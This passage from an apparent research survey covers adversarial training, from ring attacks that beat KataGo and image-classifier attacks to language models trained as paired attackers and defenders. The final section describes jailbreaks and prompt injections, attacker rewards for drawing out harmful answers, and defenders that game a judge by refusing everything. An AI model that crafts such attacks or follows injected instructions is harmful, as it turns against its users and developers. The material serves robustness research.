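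The results are weaker evidence about very large games. An agent can train on any of these five games in minutes or hours, and nobody can calculate exact exploitability in StarCraft to make the same comparison. AlphaStar's experiments partly agree with Rudolph and colleagues, since self-play alone was almost as strong as self-play combined with past opponents. AlphaStar's training also regularized the policy, in its case towards human play. But agents trained by self-play alone forgot how to beat old strategies, and adding exploiters raised the rating by another 284 points. Rudolph and colleagues did not test a league with dedicated exploiters. Their study is a good reason to try well-tuned self-play before training a population, but it doesn't show that searching for the learner's current faults is unnecessary.

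### Populations built with language models

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies PSRO to language models that search for heuristics, which are practical rules for solving problems. In safety work, GPT-Red uses a population of defender models, as a later section covers.

The compute required is a serious obstacle when each member of the population is a large model. Lanctot and colleagues note that with *K* policies for each of *n* players, PSRO's table has *K*^*n* entries. A hundred attackers and a hundred defenders make 10,000 pairings, and each pairing needs enough conversations to estimate a success rate. Rudolph and colleagues list language-model alignment and red teaming among the applications where generic policy-gradient methods might replace these more elaborate methods, but they ran no experiments with language models.

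## Superhuman Go programs that lose to trained adversaries

Go is too large for the exact calculations that Rudolph and colleagues used, so researchers train an adversary against a frozen copy of a Go program to test whether self-play has left serious faults in the program.

### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried this on simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a second humanoid tries to block it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play, against random old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over although the two never touched. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

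Seeing the blocker made the runner fall. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, though it did worse against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or exerted no force won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

Training the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

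These robots were less capable than people, so their faults might have reflected a lack of skill. Timbers and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat a Go program, but nobody had tested that program against human players.

### An adversary for KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits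 per move.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It queried KataGo's network to predict replies during its own search but had no access to the network's parameters. It began as a random network and lost almost every game, so its reward was nearly flat, the same problem that had caused Timbers and colleagues' adversary to fail in chess. Wang and colleagues overcame this in two ways. They trained the adversary to also predict details such as which player would own each point, so it could learn even from games it lost. They also started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

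The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

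They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious fault. The new adversary sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

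| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

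The adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training computation but played less than 2% as many games, because each game against a deeply searching opponent takes a lot of computation. It loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. This cycle complicates the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rarer near the top of the skill range.

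People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that a human professional would almost always convert into a win.

The same method let Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A commenter on the post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggests that these rates are low because the programs misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves leading up to them, and the adversary has learned how KataGo plays.

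### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table combines their main results, taken from the longer 2024 version of the paper. The last column compares the adversary's total training computation with that of the network it attacked, and includes the cost of any earlier adversary it started from. (The first row shows 10%, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training cost higher.)

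| Network attacked | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-built positions | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-built positions | New ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, more positions | New ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
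| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-built positions with a ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 50% longer, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

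The December 2023 results show that a year of this training did not remove the fault. One new adversary also exposed a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the recapture is forbidden by a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

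KataGo's developers added positions from both new adversaries to its training data in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring adversary against the May network, which produced the 75% in the table. The retraining took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The adversary was still improving when they stopped.

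Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the updated KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final network was slightly weaker than the original at normal Go but still clearly superhuman.

Each repair worked against the adversary it targeted. With at least 16 visits, the repaired networks usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. So they were not cycling or forgetting, as AlphaStar's self-play agents had done. But each new adversary found another version of the ring, with a different size, position or group inside. A human player can beat every version with the same knowledge, but the networks' defences did not reliably transfer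 from one version to another.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that the test might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

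The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate that the transformer is superhuman. The transformer had trained for 563 GPU-days, much less than the adversary's total, so this result is weak evidence of how much compute it would take to attack a fully trained transformer. It does show that the fault can occur without convolution.

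### Newer networks

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In April 2026 the KataGo project announced a new and very strong large network on its training site, and it has since released transformer networks. *Transformers Are Here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the transformer networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. Stronger play is weak evidence of safety from ring attacks, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to such attacks. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries, so it is unknown whether they still lose.

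### Where the fault comes from

Self-play alone did not remove this fault, even after about 57 million games. One likely reason is that both players in self-play use the same network. If it misjudges rings, neither player tries to capture one, so the error rarely leads to a loss. The poker learners that trained against an opponent with the same abstraction had a similar problem. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, because the fault appears in many Go programs trained this way.

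A gap in the opponents' play explains how the fault survived ordinary training, but not fully why repairs failed. The repaired networks had trained against many rings and still lost to new ones. They seem to have learned responses to particular rings instead of a general rule, which suggests a weakness in how they generalise.

The network's design may still affect how severe that weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. One version defended better against the ring adversary than a purely convolutional network did. Tseng and colleagues note that this design remains vulnerable to some ring positions, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

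Nine rounds may also have been too few. After about 1,200 GPU-days of training, the original adversary won 94% of games against the 2022 network with the passing patch at 4,096 visits. The separately trained adversary in the table trained for 1,401 GPU-days and won 4% against the network from the nine rounds at the same number of visits. Another, with a different starting point, won 5%. Repeated repair seems to have made new attacks harder to find, at least against a program that searches deeply.

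These are single training runs, though, and their progress is unpredictable. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary's 42% at 65,536 visits shows that the final network still had faults that deep search did not correct. The results for the hand-built positions also show no clear rise in the compute needed for an attack. The successful attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of new training, and the one on the December network took 1,098. The researchers attribute the slower run to its training schedule and to chance.

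Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for repairs. Tseng and colleagues propose ways to find attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them, and training methods that generalise better from each one. Finding attacks with less compute would help most if the problem is too few rounds of repair. If each repair covers only a narrow set of rings, the number of rounds needed could be impractically large.

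Further experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Opponents.** Researchers could train two copies of one network from scratch with equal computation, one by self-play and the other against a population with dedicated exploiters. If only the second resisted new ring attacks, without any hand-built positions, the gap in self-play's opponents would be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it.
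- **Network.** Several network designs could learn from the same collection of ring positions, with some kinds of ring left out. A design that handled the missing kinds would show that the other designs were at fault. If they all failed, the problem would be more general.
- **Rounds.** Attack and repair could continue well beyond nine rounds. After each one, several new adversaries with the same starting point would train until they won half their games at a fixed number of visits. A steady rise in the computation they needed would suggest that more rounds can eventually make attacks impractical, while a level cost would suggest that the repairs are not generalising.

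## How strong an adversary must be, and when it is too strong

The attacks on KataGo took hundreds of GPU-days of training. Whether a learner needs such a strong adversary is easier to study with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes. The adversary tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

### The worst case as a formula

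Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimax problem, in which the learner minimises the most that an adversary can make it lose:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct class, and θ is the classifier's parameters. The loss *L* is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The adversary chooses a change δ from a set *S* of permitted changes and adds it to the picture. For example, *S* might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. E is the average over pictures. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed classifier, and the outer minimisation is training. Finding the least exploitable poker policy has the same form, with the opponent's policies in place of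 *S*.

Training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the worst case itself changes as θ changes. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the training procedure can ignore this complication. Write *g*(θ, δ) for the loss on one picture and φ(θ) for its maximum over *S*. The set *S* must be compact, which for pixel changes means closed and bounded. The gradient of *g* with respect to θ must exist for every δ and vary continuously with both θ and δ. If a single change δ₀ gives the highest loss, then

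∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ *g*(θ, δ₀)

The procedure can therefore find the worst case, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient there. Lockhart and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form about best responses in games.

If the adversary misses the worst case, training against it can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a learner has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and faces two possible attacks. Its loss is 10 + *u* + 3*v* under attack A and 10 + *u* − 3*v* under attack B. At *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, the loss is 13 under A and 7 under B. A gradient step of size 0.1 against A moves the learner to *u* = −0.1 and *v* = 0.7, which lowers the worst-case loss from 13 to 12. If the adversary finds only B, the step moves the learner to *u* = −0.1 and *v* = 1.3 instead. The loss under B falls from 7 to 6, so training appears to be working, but the loss under A rises from 13 to 13.8.

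### Tied worst cases

Mądry and colleagues also concluded that the gradient at any worst case leads downhill, even if several attacks tie for the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. When attacks tie, Danskin's theorem gives only the slope of φ in a chosen direction *h*:

slope of φ along *h* = max over tied δ₀ of *h* · ∇_θ *g*(θ, δ₀)

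A step is therefore sure to help only if it lowers the loss from every tied attack. In the example, A and B each cause a loss of 10 at *u* = 0 and *v* = 0. A step of 0.1 against A lowers the loss from A to 9 but raises the loss from B to 10.8, and a smaller step also raises the worst-case loss. Lowering *u* alone would have reduced both losses.

Near-ties between attacks are common in real networks. Cevher shows in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* that searches from different starting points find different changes to the same picture, with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on attacked pictures fall steadily during training. In the example, the next step is against B and brings *v* back to 0, which leaves both attacks at 9.8. The errors of successive steps therefore cancel, and something similar may happen in large networks.

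It is still unclear how much the correction matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method based on the correct reading of the theorem. It made networks robust faster early in training, but only those with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling signals inside a network). The standard method still did better on networks of the usual design, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

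### Single-step and multi-step attacks

A 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows how misleading a weak adversary can be. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The single-step attack calculates once how the loss depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. The multi-step attack changes the pixels a little at a time and recalculates after each step. If a step takes the picture outside *S*, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted picture.

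The table gives the accuracy of three copies of one network, each trained on different pictures.

| Pictures used in training | Unaltered pictures | Single-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Single-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on single-step attacks appeared almost immune, but the 20-step attack fooled it on every picture. It was also more accurate on pictures altered by the single-step attack than on unaltered ones, which was a warning sign. The single-step adversary produced such a narrow range of changes that the network could overfit to them. Training on 7-step attacks did make the network more robust, but it still misclassified more than half the pictures under the 20-step attack and lost about 8 points of accuracy on unaltered ones.

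How strong an adversary must be depends on how much it may change the input. Mądry and colleagues found that when only very small changes were allowed, the loss was often close to linear over the allowed range. A one-step attack then reached nearly the same point as a many-step attack, so it was reasonable to train against the one-step attack.

To check the multi-step attack, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks outside *S*, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving good robustness at least to the kind of change used in training.

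### Searches that miss errors

An adversary can search thoroughly and still miss errors if it maximises the wrong quantity. Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Cevher's lecture, shows that maximising this loss can lead the adversary away from real errors.

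In a ten-class version of their example, one change to a picture gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The loss is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2, but the classifier still chooses the correct class. A second change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, although the loss is only 0.71. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy selects the first change and misses the error.

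Robey and colleagues had the adversary maximise the margin instead, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the correct class's score. The margin is positive only when the classifier is wrong. The learner still minimised cross-entropy, so their objectives were no longer exact opposites. On CIFAR-10 this gave about as much robustness as standard adversarial training. It also avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks on new images declines late in training.

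A learner can also become harder for an adversary to search without becoming safer. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked models that classify short texts, such as film reviews, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The attacks replace words or characters, guided by changes in the model's confidence. The researchers rescaled an ordinary model's outputs, which raised its average confidence from 97% to almost 100% without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy under one attack rose from 20% to 59%. Confidence that stays near 100% hardly responds to a changed word, so the adversary's own reward became flat and gave the attack almost nothing to follow.

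Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker corrected for the scaling. Some training methods cause the same overconfidence by accident. One of them, a version of Latorre and colleagues' corrected method adapted for text, scored 61% under the same attack.

Training may fail even when the adversary finds the exact worst case every time. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses may never converge, even with a linear classifier. The game has only one pure-strategy equilibrium, which is robust, but training can fail to reach it, much as the rock-paper-scissors players kept cycling.

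### An adversary that always wins

Mądry and colleagues also saw a strong adversary prevent learning. When they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits under multi-step attacks, the networks ended up giving the same answer for every picture. The same networks could learn to recognise unaltered digits accurately. Larger networks learned under the same attacks, so whether the adversary was too strong depended on what the learner could represent.

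In reinforcement learning, an adversary that always wins makes the reward flat, because the learner's success rate *p* is zero and so is *p*(1 − *p*). Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using an adversary that builds mazes. It places the learner, a goal and blocks, and the learner must reach the goal while seeing only its own surroundings. An adversary rewarded with the negative of the learner's score has an incentive to wall off the goal.

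Their solution, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the learner's regret, estimated as the second agent's score minus the learner's. The invented scores below show how the two rewards differ. Faster solutions score higher.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Reward for a pure adversary | Reward for a regret adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
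| Short detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure adversary does equally well with any of the last three mazes, but only the one with the walled-off goal is certain to keep defeating the learner as it improves. The regret adversary gets no reward from that maze because both agents fail. It prefers the short detour, the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Once the learner can solve it, the adversary has to move on to the long detour.

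Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's policy minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and second agent jointly play a best response. If, in addition, some policy solves every solvable maze and the reward for success is always clearly higher than the reward for failure, the learner's policy will also solve every solvable maze.

After training, five learners from each method made 10 attempts each at mazes designed by people. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED learners reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners trained against the pure adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED learners reached the goal in 18% of attempts, and the other two groups never did.

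In a second experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The researchers first limited the adversary's strength to a tenth of the robot's, then raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. The pure adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable without such a limit.

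### Problems with regret

A regret adversary also has to learn, and its task is difficult. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that it must set more than 169 parameters of a maze before receiving any reward. In their experiments, it often settled on a narrow range of designs.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses no learned adversary. The method generates random mazes, estimates the learner's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the learner only on stored mazes. This resembles how AlphaStar's league chose past opponents. Learners trained on stored mazes for 250 million steps clearly outperformed PAIRED learners trained for 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues stress that the theory describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee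 that training will reach one.

PAIRED also failed in a car-racing game, where the adversary designs the track. The adversary found tracks that suited the second agent, and the learner fell behind and never recovered. The adversary could then earn regret from simpler and simpler tracks. Mediratta and colleagues report that after 5 million steps, the learner still could not drive simple round tracks that the second agent found easy.

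They tried two fixes. One was a bonus that kept all three policies more random, so the adversary continued to explore new designs. The other trained the learner to imitate the second agent, which had already solved the tasks the learner was failing. The table gives the average success rate on 12 test mazes.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
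| PAIRED with the randomness bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Stored random mazes | 64% |

A version with both repairs, in which the two agents imitated each other, beat the stored-level method at car racing, so the original adversary's poor results came largely from how it was trained. But in the mazes, the repaired adversary still did no better than generating levels at random and selecting carefully among them. Jiang and colleagues expect random search to do worse when useful levels are rarer.

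The accuracy of a regret estimate also depends on the second agent used to measure it. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if this agent stops improving, the adversary can't continue to train the learner. When both agents fail a task, regret doesn't show whether the task is impossible or just too hard for them.

Even if regret were measured perfectly, some of it would be impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) observe in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If a maze has a fork with the goal hidden on one side, a learner that can't see the goal will sometimes choose the wrong side, while the best policy for that particular maze goes straight to it. Once the learner's regret on other mazes falls below its regret on these forks, the adversary keeps choosing forks, and the learner stops improving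 on the other mazes. Their method continues to train on the remaining levels while keeping the worst-case guarantee, and in their experiments learning continued after ordinary regret training had stalled.

### A discriminator that is too good

Image generators trained as generative adversarial networks have a related problem. The learner is a generator that turns random numbers into pictures. Its adversary, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a picture is real. In the original design, the generator minimises the average of ln(1 − *D*) over its own pictures.

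Let *D* be the logistic function of a score *s*, as in the earlier one-parameter example. The derivative of ln(1 − *D*) with respect to *s* is −*D*. The size of this gradient falls from 0.5 when the discriminator rates a picture as equally likely to be real or fake (*D* = 0.5) to 0.001 when it rates the picture as almost certainly fake (*D* = 0.001), so the generator receives the weakest signal when its pictures are worst.

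Unlike the walled-off maze, this task is still possible. The signal vanishes because of how the loss uses the discriminator's score *s*, so developers can keep the strong discriminator and change the loss. If the generator minimises −ln *D* instead, the derivative with respect to *s* is −(1 − *D*), which has size 0.999 at *D* = 0.001. Changing the loss won't help if *s* hardly changes when the picture does.

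Wasserstein networks, which Cevher's lecture also covers, address that second problem. They use the discriminator's score directly and limit how steeply it can change from one picture to another. The discriminator maximises the difference between the average scores of real and generated pictures. Under this limit, the largest difference measures how far the generated pictures are from the real ones, so a better discriminator can give the generator more useful information. Cevher notes that enforcing the limit requires approximations and that training still relies heavily on heuristics.

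### Training against realistic opponents

A developer may also prefer a limited adversary because the worst case is unlikely to occur. Davis and colleagues proposed testing poker policies against adversaries of different strengths, and they also trained policies against such adversaries. Their method is CFR-BR with a weaker opponent, whose responses to the learner need not be optimal.

They prove that this finds the best policy against any "pretty-good" responder, meaning one that always does at least as well responding to the learner's true policy as responding to a mistaken guess about it. An exact best response qualifies, and so does the best response within a simplified version of the game. Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, calls these responders "bad-case" opponents, in contrast to worst-case ones.

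In their Leduc poker experiment, Davis and colleagues used a search algorithm that learns by playing sample games against the learner's policy. It plays at random with no samples and approaches a best response as the number of samples grows. The algorithm doesn't meet the "pretty-good" definition, so the proof doesn't apply. They trained policies against versions with different numbers of samples and compared these policies with a near-equilibrium policy that could lose at most 0.002 bets per game.

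Each trained policy outperformed the near-equilibrium policy against responders that used no more samples than its training opponent. For example, a policy trained against an opponent using 10,000 samples won more from responders using 1,000 or 10,000. It lost only a little when it played the near-equilibrium policy directly. But the trained policies were highly exploitable, and responders with many more samples than the training opponent could beat them.

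This is a good trade if the developer knows how much searching real opponents can do, as may be the case when a poker program's policy is private and its matches are short. It is much riskier when opponents can study a fixed policy for as long as they like, as the KataGo attackers did.

### Conditions for a useful adversary

Searching harder makes an adversary more likely to find the worst case, but doesn't ensure that the learner can improve in response. A useful adversary has to meet four conditions:

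1. It responds to the current learner and comes close to its worst case. Developers can test this by giving the search more steps, new starting points or a different method. If the learner's losses rise sharply, the original adversary was too weak.
2. The learner can sometimes beat it. Some change within the learner's reach must improve its score. A second agent that succeeds shows that a task is possible, but a second agent that fails doesn't show that it is impossible.
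3. It stays within situations that matter. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then recognise it. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on generated levels won't prepare a learner for its real task if the two are too different. An attacker that earns its reward by making a language model produce gibberish can have the same problem.
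4. The scoring counts its wins correctly. A high loss has to correspond to a real error, and the adversary must be able to detect when it is getting closer to one. Otherwise training may correct harmless behaviour, or the learner may appear safe because the search had nothing to follow.

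## Training attackers and defenders together in language models

Attacks on language models usually consist of text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Since 2025, several research groups have trained an attacker and a defender together, where the attacker writes such text and the defender has to withstand it.

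### The training loop

Each round starts with a seed, a plainly worded request. The attacker rewrites it as a prompt meant to get past the defender, and the defender answers. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result, and both sides learn from the scores. Some seeds are harmless, because a defender trained only on harmful requests could get the highest score by refusing everything.

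*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), trains two separate models at the same time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO also has two models but updates only one at a time. In the largest of these projects, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacker against a population of defenders, then used its attacks to train another model, GPT-5.6.

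| System | Weights | Attacker's reward | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | The negative of the defender's, plus bonuses for format and for keeping the seed's intent | Neither role |
| AdvGame | Two models | The defender's goals, swapped between harmful and harmless seeds | Neither model |
| AdvGRPO | Two models | How far the answer fulfils a harmful request, plus a score for the prompt itself | One model at a time, for 10 steps |
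| GPT-Red | One attacker, several defenders | Success of a valid attack | Neither side in the main loop |

### One model or two

Because the attacker and defender share weights, Self-RedTeam needs no more memory than ordinary training of a defender on fixed attacks. It takes 44–48% longer because it has to generate the attacks. Each role writes reasoning that the other doesn't see, and the procedure compares rewards only within the same role. Liu and colleagues found this separation of rewards critical for training a single model on opposite goals.

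Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between attacker and defender because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights could also make the attacker worse, for example by teaching it to refuse to write attacks. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) attributes the conflict to both roles' training updates changing the same parameters, and removes it by giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

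In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that one model playing both roles tends to become consistent with itself instead of putting real pressure on the defender. Self-play left a similar gap when training Go programs. La Malfa and colleagues also recommend separate adapters on a frozen base model.

### What a zero-sum reward guarantees

Liu and colleagues justify their game with a theorem. Suppose the judge scores every answer from −1 to 1, a plain refusal scores 0, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Then, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

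A defender can always score 0 by refusing every prompt, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If some prompt led the defender to give an answer worth less than 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

This guarantee covers only what the judge labels unsafe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The guarantee also allows a useless defender, because a defender that refuses everything is in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only requests that are best refused. La Malfa and colleagues make the same criticism.

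The argument also requires a strictly zero-sum game. Otherwise the attacker may have no reason to send a prompt that the defender handles badly, so the fault can survive at equilibrium. *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and defender together, therefore uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

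In practice, Self-RedTeam's reward is more detailed than the theorem's. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The table gives the defender's reward with each component set to 1 for illustration.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | For harmlessness | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
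| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Any harmless answer without a refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of these totals, so it can win by drawing out either a harmful answer or a needless refusal. It also gets a bonus if its prompt keeps the seed's intent. Without that bonus, it could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts and leave the defender with few harmless prompts to train on.

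The judge's labels don't measure quality, so an excellent reply to a harmless prompt earns the same +2 as a barely adequate reply, and no attacker can change that.

### Gibberish and swapped goals

AdvGame's judge makes finer distinctions. For a harmful request, it scores what Paulus and colleagues call a deflection, an answer that engages with the topic and offers safe, related information, above a blunt refusal or an unreadable answer. For a harmless request, it gives the more helpful answer a higher score.

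A strictly zero-sum game works badly with this judge. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show why.

| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's score for deflection | Zero-sum attacker | Attacker with swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum attacker gets as much reward for provoking gibberish as for obtaining harmful instructions. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes its task too easy, because it can win with prompts that merely confuse the defender. The defender then gets little practice against prompts that would make it do harm.

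Their remedy is to give the attacker the defender's two goals, compliance and deflection, but swap which kind of request each applies to. The attacker wins if the defender complies when the seed is harmful or deflects when it is harmless. A gibberish reply does neither, so the attacker no longer gains by provoking one. To win, it has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, and the defender needs to learn not to confuse the two.

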